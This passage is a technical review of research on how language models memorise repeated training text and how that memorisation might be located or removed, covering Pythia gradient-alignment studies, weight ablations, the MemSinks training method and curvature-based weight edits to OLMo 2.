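The optimiser changes the weights by subtracting an update, which is a sum of parts. Each sequence in the batch contributes one part. Another comes from the gradients of earlier batches, and another from weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The change in loss is therefore also a sum, in which a part u contributes −Φ · u. An inner product equals the lengths of the two vectors multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them, so

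contribution of u = −‖Φ‖ · ‖u‖ · cos(Φ, u)

The researchers call these three factors sensitivity, magnitude and alignment. Sensitivity, ‖Φ‖, measures how strongly the loss on x reacts to changes in the weights, and magnitude, ‖u‖, measures how far the update moves the weights. Alignment, the cosine, runs from −1 to 1. The update lowers the loss on x when alignment is positive and raises it when alignment is negative.

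For an example with two weights and invented numbers, let Φ be (3, 4), which gives a sensitivity of 5. The table shows three updates with the same magnitude, 0.01:

| Update | Alignment | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0.006, 0.008) | 1 | −0.05 |
| (0.008, −0.006) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, −0.01) | −0.8 | +0.04 |

An inner product is a sum over weights, so the researchers can also add up the terms for each layer separately. The layers' shares sum to the alignment for the whole model. A layer's share depends on the size of its gradient and update as well as on their directions.

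Self-alignment is a sequence's alignment with the update from its own copy. Forgetting pressure is negative alignment with updates from other text. To measure both, the researchers simulated one training step at each of 33 checkpoints. They added the sampled sequences to a batch of 1,024 sequences from the end of the training data. *Copy First, Translate Later* (Körner, Matveev and colleagues, 2026) had earlier added translated text to simulated batches in the same way. The results show what a copy would do at a given checkpoint, whether or not the real training included one there.

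### Repair and overwriting

The results for Pythia 1B, averaged over each group for most of training, were:

| Group | Self-alignment | Alignment with other text |
|---|---|---|
| Recited | 0.3 to 0.4 | Negative, and falling until the end |
| Recollected | About 0.25 | Near zero |
| Both control groups | About 0.18 | Near zero |

Training on other text at first helped the model learn the recited sequences, but from step 256 it began to raise their loss. This forgetting pressure was strongest in layers 0 to 3 of the model's 16 layers, where weight decay also worked against recited text. Self-alignment was also highest in the lower layers for both kinds of memorised text. The MLP layers contributed about twice as much to self-alignment for memorised text as for the controls. For recollected text, however, the input embeddings contributed about as much as the MLP layers.

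The researchers use these measurements to explain why a recited sequence needs repeated copies. Updates from other text keep erasing the sequence from the lower layers, and each new copy restores it. A recollected sequence lasts without new copies because it depends on directions in weight space that other updates hardly affect. The forgetting pressure was weaker in larger models, which could explain why *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) found that larger models forget less.

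If this is right, the model would store heavily duplicated text in weights that training on ordinary text constantly changes, while memories of rare text would be better isolated. This is the reverse of the usual expectation that heavily duplicated text gets dedicated components.

### Differences that come before the memory

Some differences between the groups appear too early to be effects of memorisation. Self-alignment was higher for memorised text from the beginning of training, before the model had stored anything. The loss on recollected sequences had separated from the loss on the controls by step 1,000. By then, the model had read about 1 per cent of the corpus, so even a sequence with five copies had only about a 5 per cent chance of having appeared. The model must have predicted this text better because of what it had learned from other text, such as common phrasing or near-duplicates.

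Self-alignment is also an indirect measure of learning. Pythia's optimiser, AdamW, divides the gradient for each weight by the usual size of that weight's recent gradients. Without this division, a sequence's own update would point in almost the same direction as its gradient, and self-alignment would be close to 1 for every sequence. The difference between 0.35 and 0.18 therefore partly reflects which weights the gradient falls on. How much a copy lowers the loss also depends on sensitivity, which was highest for recited text, and on update magnitude, which was lowest for it.

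Recollected text and controls both faced almost no forgetting pressure, so its absence cannot explain why the model memorised the recollected text. Of the two kinds of alignment in the table, only self-alignment differs between recollected sequences and controls, and it already differed before the model had seen most of these sequences.

Uncounted near-duplicates could make the recollected group a mixture of sequences that behave like recited text and sequences that behave like the controls. If about 40 per cent behaved like recited text, the group's average self-alignment would be about 0.25, as observed. But such a mixture should also show some forgetting pressure, and the group's average was near zero. Near-duplicates may therefore explain how some of these sequences survived, but probably not the whole pattern.

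### Whether forgetting pressure is a cause or a result

Forgetting pressure could be a result of having many copies rather than the reason a sequence needs them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one pass through the corpus takes 100,000 steps and each copy of a passage lowers its loss by 0.1. A passage with 1,000 copies appears about once every 100 steps, so if its loss stays level, other updates must raise it by 0.1 every 100 steps. If a passage with two copies also has a level loss, other updates raise it by only 0.2 over the whole pass, which is 500 times slower. Text with more copies would therefore show more forgetting pressure even if the model stored both passages in the same way.

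The researchers' prediction test fits this reading. They trained a linear classifier to predict, from measurements at one checkpoint, which of the 128 sequences the final model would memorise. At step 10,000 in Pythia 1B, the classifier was right for 84.4 per cent of the sequences when it used loss alone. Adding the alignments, sensitivity and magnitude raised this to 90.6 per cent, a difference of 8 sequences. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the gain was larger, from 77.3 to 88.3 per cent. The classifier treated forgetting pressure as a sign that the model would memorise a sequence.

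The near-zero pressure on the controls is also hard to reconcile with direct measurements of forgetting. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, estimated how much training on a batch improved the same deduplicated Pythia models' predictions of that batch. They compared sampled training sequences with 2,000 held-out ones:

effect = change on trained text − change on held-out text

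The changes are in log-likelihood, measured from just before the model trained on the batch to a later checkpoint. Subtracting the second change removes the model's general improvement. The effect was clear right after training on a batch, but for many batches it was no longer detectable by the end of the first pass through the corpus. The batches were random samples from a deduplicated corpus, so most of their text probably had few copies. Models therefore forget rare text, even though the alignment measure shows almost no pressure on it.

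Timing probably explains the discrepancy. A sequence with 1,000 copies has always appeared recently, so at any checkpoint other text may still be eroding what the model learned from the last copy. A sequence with two copies has usually either not appeared yet or last appeared tens of thousands of steps ago, in which case most of the forgetting may already be over. The researchers also chose the recollected group from sequences that the final model still recites, so a rare sequence that the model had learned and then lost would count as a control.

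Other experiments support the idea that copies repair memories. When Wei and colleagues inserted copies only in the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorised the texts. *Learning, Forgetting, Remembering*, by Leybzon and Kervadec, reports that models sometimes forget examples and memorise them again later, often in cycles, but mostly retain those memorised early. *Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* finds that memorisation in OLMo 2 13B increases with repetition and is strongly biased towards recent data.

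Panwar, Weiss and colleagues (2025), in *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization*, trained models for several passes over their training data and found that memorisation neither accumulated steadily nor depended only on recent exposure. They attribute it to pattern recognition, which would mean that the kind of text also matters.

A clearer test would assign duplicate counts to texts at random, stop inserting copies once the texts reached the same loss, and measure how fast the model forgot each one. If texts with many copies were stored in more exposed weights, the model should forget them faster. If it forgot all the texts at the same rate, the difference in forgetting pressure would come from the copies alone.

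### What the simulated updates leave out

Eichin and colleagues tested the calculation on EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, and it reproduced the changes in loss from simulated steps with an average error below 0.01 per cent. But they say the method is not designed to give causal explanations. When they used its scores to predict how different training data would change a model, the results were poor, as were those of the established methods they compared it with.

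Pythia's simulated steps also differ from its real ones. AdamW's running average of gradients gives 90 per cent of the weight to earlier batches and 10 per cent to the current one. The public checkpoints do not include this average, so the researchers left out the contribution of earlier batches. In EuroLLM, that contribution changed sign from one checkpoint to the next, so it can work against the current batch. The omission matters less for the direction of a single sequence's update than for the total effect of a real step.

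The checkpoints also lack AdamW's running average of gradient sizes, which it uses to scale each update. The researchers estimated these sizes from 256 other sequences and calculated that this would change the updates by about 4 per cent, or less than 10 per cent if the gradients were moderately uneven. These figures do not cover a weight that only one sequence in 10,000 uses, because a sample of 256 would miss such a sequence about 97 per cent of the time, whereas AdamW's average covers roughly 20 batches, or 20,000 sequences. The simulation would then treat the weight as almost unused and exaggerate its updates. Components dedicated to a few passages would consist of such weights, so the estimate is least reliable for the components that matter most here.

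### Removing the most influential weights

To test whether their measurements had located the memories, the researchers removed weights from the final models. They scored each weight by adding up its contribution, over all checkpoints up to a chosen step, to lowering the loss when the model trained on the 64 memorised sequences. They then set the highest-scoring weights to zero and counted the sequences that were still 32-extractable.

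The researchers left out the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens. These had some of the highest scores, but removing them harmed performance on control text as quickly as it stopped recitation. The researchers conclude that the high scores are a by-product of training and that the memories do not depend on the embeddings.

When the weights were chosen using scores from the first 2,000 steps, removing 0.0002 of the eligible weights in Pythia 1B stopped almost all recitation. With scores from later in training, removing 0.00002 was enough. The paper's main text labels these sets "top-K%", but the appendix defines them as fractions of the eligible weights, not percentages. The model has about 806 million weights outside the embeddings, so the two sets contain about 161,000 and 16,000 weights.

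The smaller removals raised the loss on control text by less than 0.1, while the largest broke the model. A rise of 0.1 increases perplexity by about 10 per cent. Hard Concrete did similar damage to Pythia 6.9B, but Chang and colleagues used it to delete one sequence at a time, and this removal stopped 64 at once.

A little damage is enough to stop exact recitation, though. Even before any removal, the researchers could not reproduce 10 to 20 per cent of the sequences they had taken from the public list. They attribute this to small numerical differences between their hardware and software and those used to produce the list. If such small differences can stop so many recitations, slight damage to the weights could stop far more. If a removal gave each token an independent 10 per cent chance of changing, only about 3 per cent of 32-token continuations would remain intact, or about 2 of the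 64.

The researchers also tried replacing the selected weights with the average weight in their group, with similar results. But weights in a network are usually spread around zero, so their average is close to zero, and replacing them with it is almost the same as setting them to zero.

The experiment also does not establish what else the weights do. The researchers scored the weights on the same 64 sequences they tested, so the selected weights could serve those sequences in particular or recitation in general. They acknowledge that the effects on other predictions are unclear. A useful comparison would select weights in the same way, but by their contributions to control text. If removing those weights also stopped recitation, the first set would not be specific to memorised text.

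The main problem for the question of duplication is that the researchers scored the weights on recited and recollected sequences together. They could instead have scored the weights on recited text alone, removed weights based on those scores, and tested both groups. If the model could still produce the recollected text but not the recited text, this would be evidence that the two depend on different weights.

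### A single head in the first layer

Outside the embeddings, self-alignment was highest in the MLP layers, but most of the weights selected for removal were in attention layers. The two measures can give different results because an MLP layer may contribute more in total through many weights that each have a small effect.

Updates from recited sequences also aligned with each other, so training on one tended to lower the loss on the others. Until about step 20,000, this alignment came mostly from the lower attention layers. The researchers take the alignment as a sign of a shared mechanism for recitation, but it may arise simply because licences and legal notices resemble each other.

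They then set each head to zero in the three attention layers with the highest alignment. In Pythia 1B, removing head 0 of layer 0 left only 5 of 32 recited sequences and 1 of 32 recollected sequences extractable. They found a similar effect in the smaller models.

The same head therefore matters for both heavily copied and rare text, which is evidence against a separate route for text with many copies. But removing it also raised the loss on control text by about 0.25, a 28 per cent increase in perplexity. By Hernandez's rough figures, halving the size of an 800-million-parameter model raises the loss by only 0.2. The model may need this head for all text, not just for recitation.

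The researchers found no such head in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more, and suggest that larger models have several copies of the mechanism. Head size could also be part of the reason. The 1-billion-parameter model has 8 heads per layer, each with about 2.1 million weights, roughly 130 times as many as the smallest effective set of individual weights. The 1.4-billion-parameter model has 16 heads per layer in layers of the same width, so removing one head removes half as many weights.

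## Training a model to keep repeated text in separate neurons

The Pythia experiments looked for memorised text in models trained in the ordinary way. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) first tried to remove repeated text from such models, but this damaged them. They then changed the training method so that repeated text would collect in neurons chosen in advance, which they could switch off afterwards.

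### Repeated stories and repeated random text

The researchers trained 344-million-parameter transformers on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. One training set contained 20,000 stories that appeared once each and 100 other stories that appeared 128 times each, about 16 million tokens in total. For a second set, they attached a string of random tokens, called a canary, to each of the 100 repeated stories.

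They then ranked the MLP neurons for the repeated sequences with Hard Concrete and Integrated Gradients, two of the methods that Chang and colleagues had tested on pretrained models. They set the top-ranked neurons in each layer to zero and measured how much the loss rose on the repeated sequences and on new stories.

Integrated Gradients removed the canaries effectively with little damage to the model, but it was less effective on the repeated stories and did more damage. Hard Concrete did not remove either kind of text well, and it too did more damage when the target was a story. Both kinds had 128 copies, so the number of copies cannot explain the difference. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that memorised natural text becomes entangled with general language ability. An earlier version of the work, *Disentangling Sequence Memorization and General Capability in Large Language Models*, states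 that training isolates memorised sequences in specific neurons only if the sequences are highly atypical.

The rise in loss is not a fair way to compare the two kinds of text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a model that has completely forgotten a canary has a loss of about 10.8 on its random tokens. A story that the model never memorised might have a loss of only 1.5, so a rise of 1.5 would mean that the model had completely forgotten a story but had forgotten very little of a canary.

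The damage is also hard to interpret because the new stories resemble the repeated ones. Neither ranking method screens out neurons that help to predict any children's story, and removing those neurons makes the model worse at predicting the new stories too. The researchers could have ranked neurons in the same way for stories that appeared only once, to see how much of the damage was related to memorisation.

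### Why training might favour shared storage

Ghosal and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for entanglement. They analyse a network with two weight matrices and no non-linear function between them. Under certain starting conditions, training such a network leads to the solution with the smallest sum of squared entries in the product of the two matrices. If Δ is the change in output needed to memorise a sequence, storing it in a direction of its own adds ‖Δ‖² to this sum. Spreading the change over the k directions that the network already uses, plus one new one, adds at most

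2(σ₁ + … + σₖ)‖Δ‖/(k + 1) + ‖Δ‖²/(k + 1)

where σ₁ to σₖ are the strengths of the existing directions. Suppose that ‖Δ‖ is 2, k is 3 and the strengths add up to 0.5. Separate storage then adds 4 and shared storage at most 1.5, so training will not end in the separate solution.

The proof assumes that a shared solution of this kind can fit all the training data, which is a large part of what needs explaining. The number of copies also doesn't affect the result, because the final network fits the sequence exactly however often it occurs. If real training worked this way, extra copies alone would not move a passage into dedicated components.

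### The forerunner in image classifiers

The new training method builds on one for image classifiers. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, gave 10 per cent of their training images a random wrong label for the network to memorise. They then removed the most influential neurons one by one until the network's answer changed. In convolutional layers, they removed whole channels, each the output of one filter. Changing the answer required removing an average of 5.1 neurons for mislabelled images and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. The neurons were scattered over several layers, with a similar distribution for both groups.

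These numbers may overstate how compactly the network stores a wrong label. The network's general features all favour the true label, so slightly weakening the memorised label may be enough to change the answer.

Maini and colleagues then tried to choose which neurons would memorise each image. Ordinary dropout switches off random neurons at each training step. Their version, example-tied dropout, keeps some neurons always on. It also assigns each training image a small fixed set of other neurons, which are on only when the network trains on that image. After training, they switched off all the image-specific neurons. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after. For mislabelled images, an answer counts as accurate if it matches the wrong label used in training.

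| Dataset | Mislabelled images | Correctly labelled images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 99.3 → 3.1 | 99.9 → 90.8 | 79.3 → 82.7 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 → 0.1 | 100 → 99.2 | 99.0 → 99.3 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.6 → 1.4 | 99.9 → 95.8 | 89.5 → 89.6 |

The removal was almost complete. On CIFAR-10, a network with 82.7 per cent accuracy that had never seen the wrong labels would match about 2 per cent of them by chance. Limited capacity does not explain this, because networks with ordinary dropout or fewer weights still memorised more than 99 per cent of the wrong labels. Among images whose labels had not been changed, most of those the network could no longer classify were ambiguous, unusual or mislabelled in the original dataset.

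The method did not transfer easily to language. When *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* applied it to four-layer language models, memorisation fell to zero, but the models also failed to learn ordinary text. In similar models trained on number sequences, accuracy fell from 97.0 to 41.6 per cent.

### Why masking gradients was not enough

Ghosal and colleagues first tried a stricter separation, based on a method called gradient routing. Repeated stories could change only one group of MLP neurons (the memorisation neurons), and all other stories could change only the rest (the general neurons). Even with every neuron on, the resulting model did worse on new stories than a normally trained one, because its general neurons had learned nothing from the repeated stories. Switching off the memorisation neurons made it do even worse, and this further drop in performance grew as training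 went on.

The memorisation neurons still affected the model's output on all text. If they raised the score of the word "dragon" by 1 in every story, for example, the other neurons would learn to lower it by 1. Removing the memorisation neurons would then leave the score 1 too low. The researchers call this co-adaptation.

They take their mathematical analysis to show that this dependence grows with further training. But the lower bound they prove is proportional to Nγ(1 − γ)^N, where N is the number of later updates and γ is the learning rate. This bound rises until N reaches about 1/γ, then shrinks towards zero, so it does not guarantee lasting growth.

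*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) deals with co-adaptation by setting the removable weights to zero whenever the model trains on text whose content it should keep. The other weights then learn to work without them. The method separates chosen areas of knowledge rather than repeated passages.

### How memorisation sinks work

The final method, MemSinks, has five steps:

1. Divide the neurons in each MLP layer into a shared group, which is always on, and a pool.
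2. Give every training sequence an identifier.
3. Use the identifier to select a random subset of the pool, so that every copy of a sequence switches on the same subset.
4. Train the shared neurons and the selected pool neurons together, with the rest of the pool off.
5. After training, switch off the whole pool.

In the 344-million-parameter model, each MLP layer had 4,096 neurons, of which 70 per cent were shared. The other 1,229 or so formed a pool, and each sequence used 30 per cent of the pool, or about 369 neurons. The average pool neuron was therefore active for about 30 of the 100 repeated stories and 6,000 of the 20,000 others. Any two stories had about 111 pool neurons per layer in common, and no neuron belonged to just one story, so only the combination of neurons was specific to a story.

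Unlike gradient masking, this method lets the shared neurons learn from all the text. They also have less opportunity to adapt to particular pool neurons, because each pool neuron is off for most sequences.

### Why repetition moves a memory into the pool

MemSinks uses the cycle of forgetting and repair that *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* describes for duplicated text in Pythia. Every other sequence can disturb the shared neurons, but only about 30 per cent of those sequences use a given pool neuron. The pool therefore keeps more of a repeated passage than the shared neurons do before the next copy arrives. This lowers the loss on that copy and makes the update smaller, so the shared neurons also learn less of the passage.

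To observe the cycle, Ghosal and colleagues trained models with one TinyStories sequence repeated every 40 updates. In standard training, the loss on that sequence kept swinging widely between copies. With MemSinks, the loss was lower and swung less. The researchers measured the loss with the sequence's pool neurons on, so the result shows that the combined network forgot less, but not how much the shared neurons stored on their own.

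They also derive bounds on the score that each group of neurons gives to the correct next token after N training steps, k of them on copies of the passage:

shared ≤ γk(1 − c_min) − γ(N − k) · ε · c_min

pool ≥ γk(1 − c_max) − γ(N − k) · ρ · ε · c_max

In each line, the first term represents learning from the copies and the second represents forgetting caused by other text. The constants c_min and c_max bound the probability the model gives to any token, and ε measures how similar the activations are for different sequences. The masking ratio, ρ, is the share of other sequences for which the pool neurons are on, so a lower ratio means less forgetting in the pool.

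The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Each copy adds 1 to the score, and each of the other sequences subtracts 0.02 from any group of neurons that is on.

| Copies among 1,000 sequences | Shared neurons | Pool, ρ = 0.3 | Pool, ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5.5 | 19.2 | 11.4 |
| 100 | 82.0 | 94.6 | 87.4 |

When a passage has 100 copies, the shared neurons store almost as much of it as the pool does, because too little other text comes between copies to erase it. By this reasoning, very frequent text would be harder to separate, unless the smaller updates from later copies offset the difficulty. The bounds do not account for these smaller updates.

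The bounds also have technical weaknesses. Ghosal and colleagues assume that no other sequence has the same next token as the passage, so other text never reinforces the passage. They define ε as the smallest similarity to any other sequence, but they need the largest to guarantee how much the pool retains. The bounds are therefore better as an illustration of the mechanism than as proof of it.

### Remaining memorisation and general ability

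Ghosal and colleagues tested MemSinks at three model sizes, always with the pool turned off. They used SlimPajama, a large collection of mostly web text, for the two larger models.

| Model | Training text | Repeated text | Loss on repeated text | Loss on new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 344M | 16 million tokens of TinyStories | 100 stories, 128 copies each | About 66% of the loss without memorisation | Similar to standard training |
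| 360M | 1 billion tokens, mostly SlimPajama | From a set of 5,000 TinyStories stories | At least half the gap to new stories closed | Similar to or better than training without repeats |
| 1.7B | 2 billion tokens, mostly SlimPajama | From a set of 5,000 TinyStories stories | At least half the gap to new stories closed | Similar to or better than training without repeats |

(The project page for *Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes the repeated text in the larger runs as Wikipedia articles, but the paper specifies TinyStories.)

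In the 344-million-parameter model, standard training brought the loss on the repeated stories close to zero. With MemSinks, about a third of this reduction remained after the researchers switched off the pool. The loss on these stories began to rise again late in training, which fits the idea that the shared neurons first learn a passage and then lose it. As expected, separation depended on the masking ratio. It was best at 0.3 and broke down at 0.7. Smaller models also separated the stories but lost more general ability.

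In the larger runs, standard training made the loss on repeated stories about 200 times lower than on new ones. If the loss on new stories were 1.6, the loss on repeated ones would be 0.008. Closing half the gap would raise the loss on repeated stories to about 0.8, and the typical probability of each correct token would fall from 99 to 45 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a new story. The rest of the network would still hold a lot of the text, perhaps partly in attention heads, which MemSinks does not divide.

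A loss of 0.8 might stop most exact recitation, but the researchers measured only loss, not whether the models could still reproduce the stories. They say adversarial extraction, in which an attacker tries to recover the text, still needs testing. Huang and colleagues' altered prompts would be suitable for this.

When each story had 20 copies, more than in the main runs, MemSinks reduced memorisation more strongly. This suggests that the smaller updates from later copies matter, although there was also more memorisation to remove. The models were trained on few tokens for their size. The largest had about 1.2 training tokens per parameter, whereas Wei and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter models had at least 100.

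### Copies with different identifiers

In the larger runs, the identifier was a hash, a number calculated from the document's tokens. Exact copies have the same hash, but changing one token usually changes it completely. A near-duplicate would therefore switch on a different subset of the pool.

Ghosal and colleagues tested MemSinks with inconsistent identifiers by randomly changing a story's identifier at some of its appearances. The method still worked when this happened 10 per cent of the time, but separated the stories much less well at 50 per cent. The rate can be higher than 50 per cent in natural text. Shilov and colleagues report in *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) that a tenth of the sequences with 32 exact copies in the Pile have more than 32 further near-duplicates. More than half the occurrences of such a sequence could then have a different identifier from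 the exact copies.

A similar problem has occurred in large-scale training. *Apertus* (2025) describes a language model trained with Goldfish Loss, which leaves out some tokens of each passage so that the model cannot learn the whole text. A hash selects the same tokens in every exact copy, but a shift of one token changed the selection. The model could therefore learn the tokens left out of a book's Project Gutenberg version from a web version of the same book.

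Repeated passages inside longer documents may be an even greater difficulty. A software licence can appear in thousands of files, each with different code and therefore a different hash. Only the shared neurons would be on for every copy, so they would probably learn the licence as they learn grammar. The experiments repeated whole stories, but much of the heavily copied text in real corpora consists of passages like the licence. The larger models received an identifier with every token, so a developer could give the licence its own identifier within each file, but would first have to find all the copies.

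### Useful repeated text and ordinary models

Developers sometimes repeat good text on purpose. In the 344- and 360-million-parameter models, MemSinks matched standard training with repeats on new stories and did better than training without them, so it kept the benefit of repetition. But a developer may also want a model to remember exact quotations or rare facts from repeated documents, and switching off the pool would remove these along with private data. Loss on simple stories would hardly reveal this damage, though the unusual images that Maini's classifiers lost suggest that it could be substantial.

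Keeping useful passages would require removing only selected ones, which the project page leaves to future work. This is difficult because the subsets overlap, so switching off one story's pool neurons would also switch off about 30 per cent of every other story's.

MemSinks shows that a model can keep much of its repeated text in separate neurons, but the training method imposed that separation. In the normally trained models, the researchers found no neurons they could remove cleanly, even for stories repeated 128 times, although better ranking methods might have found some.

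Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their MLP neurons for each token, are the closest ordinary equivalent to MemSinks. A learned router chooses the neurons, and Ghosal and colleagues cite evidence that the resulting groups specialise mainly in simple syntax and often overlap. Copies of a passage would mostly use the same groups, but so would other text with similar wording, so the neurons would lack the protection from other updates that MemSinks depends on.

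## Removing memorised text without naming the sequences

A developer has to set up memorisation sinks before training starts. For a model that already exists, most removal methods need a list of target passages. The weight ablations in Pythia, for example, targeted 64 chosen sequences. Some researchers have instead tried to weaken recitation in general. If the model loses other abilities in the process, those abilities must also depend on the parts they removed.

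### Why averaging hides individual memories

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) sorts directions in a model's weights by their curvature, which is how quickly the gradient of the loss changes along a direction. In a trained model the gradient is close to zero, so a step of size s along a direction with curvature c raises the loss by about ½cs². For example, a step of 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.1 if the curvature is 20, but by only about 0.0001 if the curvature is 0.02.

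They estimate curvature with the Fisher information:

curvature along u = average over texts of (g · u)²

Here u is a unit vector, and g is the gradient of the log-probability of a token drawn from the model's own predictions.

Earlier researchers had found high curvature around individual memorised examples. Merullo and colleagues argue that directions storing memorised text have low curvature when it is averaged over many texts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sample contains 10,000 texts and each contributes 1 to the curvature of a direction used for grammar, giving an average of 1. A direction that stores a single passage might get 100 from that passage and nothing from the others, giving an average of 0.01. It would rank near the bottom by average curvature despite its high curvature on that passage.

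Calculating all the curvatures exactly would take too much memory. A matrix of 4,000 by 10,000 has 40 million weights, and a table covering every pair of them would have 1.6 quadrillion entries. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces this table with two smaller ones, which have 116 million entries in total. Table A holds the average product of each pair of inputs to the matrix, and table G holds the same for the gradients at its outputs. The approximation treats inputs and output gradients as independent, so it can represent memorised text poorly when that text depends on a rare input coinciding with a particular gradient.

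### Dropping the low-curvature directions

Each table has directions (eigenvectors), each with a strength (eigenvalue). An output direction of strength λ and an input direction of strength μ define one component of the weight matrix, whose curvature is roughly λμ. Merullo and colleagues keep the components with the highest curvature until these account for a chosen share of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. For example, output strengths of 8 and 2 and input strengths of 6 and 4 give curvatures of 48, 32, 12 and 8. To keep at least 60 per cent of the total, the edit keeps the first two components and removes the others.

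The researchers applied this edit to two matrices in each of the MLP layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo 2 7B, which has 32 layers. They measured curvature on about 20 million tokens of text from the model's training mixtures. The calculation doesn't require a list of memorised passages, but they used 500 such passages to choose the layers and the 60 per cent threshold.

They then tested the model on 500 other passages from the corpus, with 64-token prompts and 48-token continuations. In a second test, the model had to supply only the last eight tokens of 512 historical quotations that were not used to choose the settings. For comparison, they tried the weight-removal method BalancedSubnet, trained on examples of memorised and ordinary text. They also tried singular value decomposition (SVD), which ranks the components of a matrix by size and uses no text.

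| Edit to OLMo 2 7B | Corpus passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

The quotations are the more informative test. BalancedSubnet learned from corpus passages, and the model could still recite most quotations afterwards, even though perplexity rose slightly more than it did with the curvature edit. A loss of general ability of this size therefore does not by itself stop the model from reciting quotations.

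SVD did almost as well as the curvature edit, with a difference of about seven of the 512 quotations. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the largest components of a matrix may happen to lie along high-curvature directions, but they did not test this directly. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage in the 1-billion-parameter model, where it left 27.7 per cent of quotations and SVD left 39.6 per cent.

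The edit introduced more than a single wrong token into each passage. On the corpus passages, the model's output needed an average of 0.70 token edits per token to match the original. Altered prompts of the kind Huang and colleagues used raised the average match from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens, a much smaller rise than they had found after gradient ascent. Even so, Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have erased the text, and they expect that further training could bring some of it back.

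### What the model lost along with recitation

The edit damaged some abilities far more than others. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Original | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| Facts from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| TriviaQA with a source text in the prompt | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
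| Science questions with the relevant fact in the prompt | 88.8 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| Mixed reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | 49.9 | 47.5 | 46.3 |

The model could still use facts in the prompt, but it was worse at recalling facts from its weights. Among the reasoning tasks, its score on true-or-false logic rose from 76.4 to 81.2 per cent, while its score on counting objects fell from 62.4 to 39.6 per cent. In one school problem about sheep, it wrote the same working as the original model but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

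These losses are evidence against components dedicated to memorisation, at least in the directions that the edit removed. Activity in the model supports this. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, the half of the directions with the lowest curvature was only 23.1 per cent more active on memorised text than on ordinary text, so ordinary text used these directions too.

But an edit can stop most recitation while preserving most factual recall. BalancedSubnet stopped 94 per cent of the corpus recitations and kept 98 per cent of the TriviaQA score. The curvature edit removes whatever only a few texts use, which includes facts and arithmetic as well as memorised passages. Its side effects show that all of these have low average curvature, but do not show that one mechanism produces them.

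A simple mathematical model helps explain why useful abilities are lost. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, analyse a linear model trained on n examples, some with wrong labels. Each example has r informative features and d random "barcode" features, which have a variance of 1 and predict nothing but allow the model to fit individual wrong labels. Dropping the weakest directions removes the barcodes. It also removes any informative feature whose variance is below

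1 + √(d / (n − r))

With d = 100 and n − r = 400, the threshold is 1.5, so a real feature with a variance of 1.2 would fall below it and be indistinguishable from the barcodes. In a language model, rare facts and exact arithmetic may be weak but useful features like this, although a transformer is far from linear.

### Whether heavily copied text would survive the edit

Merullo and colleagues did not split their results by duplicate count. They also removed near-identical passages from the corpus test set so that common templates would not dominate it. This makes the overall figure more representative of different texts, but the results do not show how duplication affects the edit.

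Extra copies of a passage should raise the average curvature of its direction, but each copy contributes less once the model is almost certain of the text. In the example with 10,000 texts, 100 copies with equal contributions would raise the average from 0.01 to 1, the same as for grammar, and the edit would keep the direction. However, when the model chooses between two tokens, the contribution is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of them. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but 0.0099 at p = 0.99, roughly the level that 128 copies produced in the largest model of Xu and colleagues. If the original contribution of 100 applied at p = 0.5, then 100 copies at p = 0.99 would give an average of about 0.04.

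The sample size also limits the effect. If a corpus has 4 trillion tokens, a random sample of 20 million has a 1 in 200,000 chance of including any given copy of a passage. A passage with 1,000 copies would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of appearing in the sample at all. So for nearly all memorised passages, the measured curvature reflects how much other text uses the same directions. Extra copies could still affect the curvature indirectly, if they led the model to store a passage in more widely used directions during training.

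The evidence is limited and mixed. The edit did the least damage to common types of fact, such as a country's largest city, while accuracy on company chief executives fell by 78 per cent relative to the original. But the fact types are ordered only roughly by frequency, and Merullo and colleagues took that ordering from an older model with a different corpus. A fact can also appear in many wordings, unlike an exact copy.

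In the paper's sample outputs, OLMo 2 7B still continued the preamble to the United States Constitution correctly after the edit, but it no longer reproduced the witches' chant from *Macbeth* and placed the Dursleys' house in London. All three texts are famous and presumably have many copies in the pretraining data, so a high count does not guarantee that a text survives the edit. A better test would apply the edit to the models of Wei and colleagues, which were trained on passages with randomly assigned counts of up to 256.

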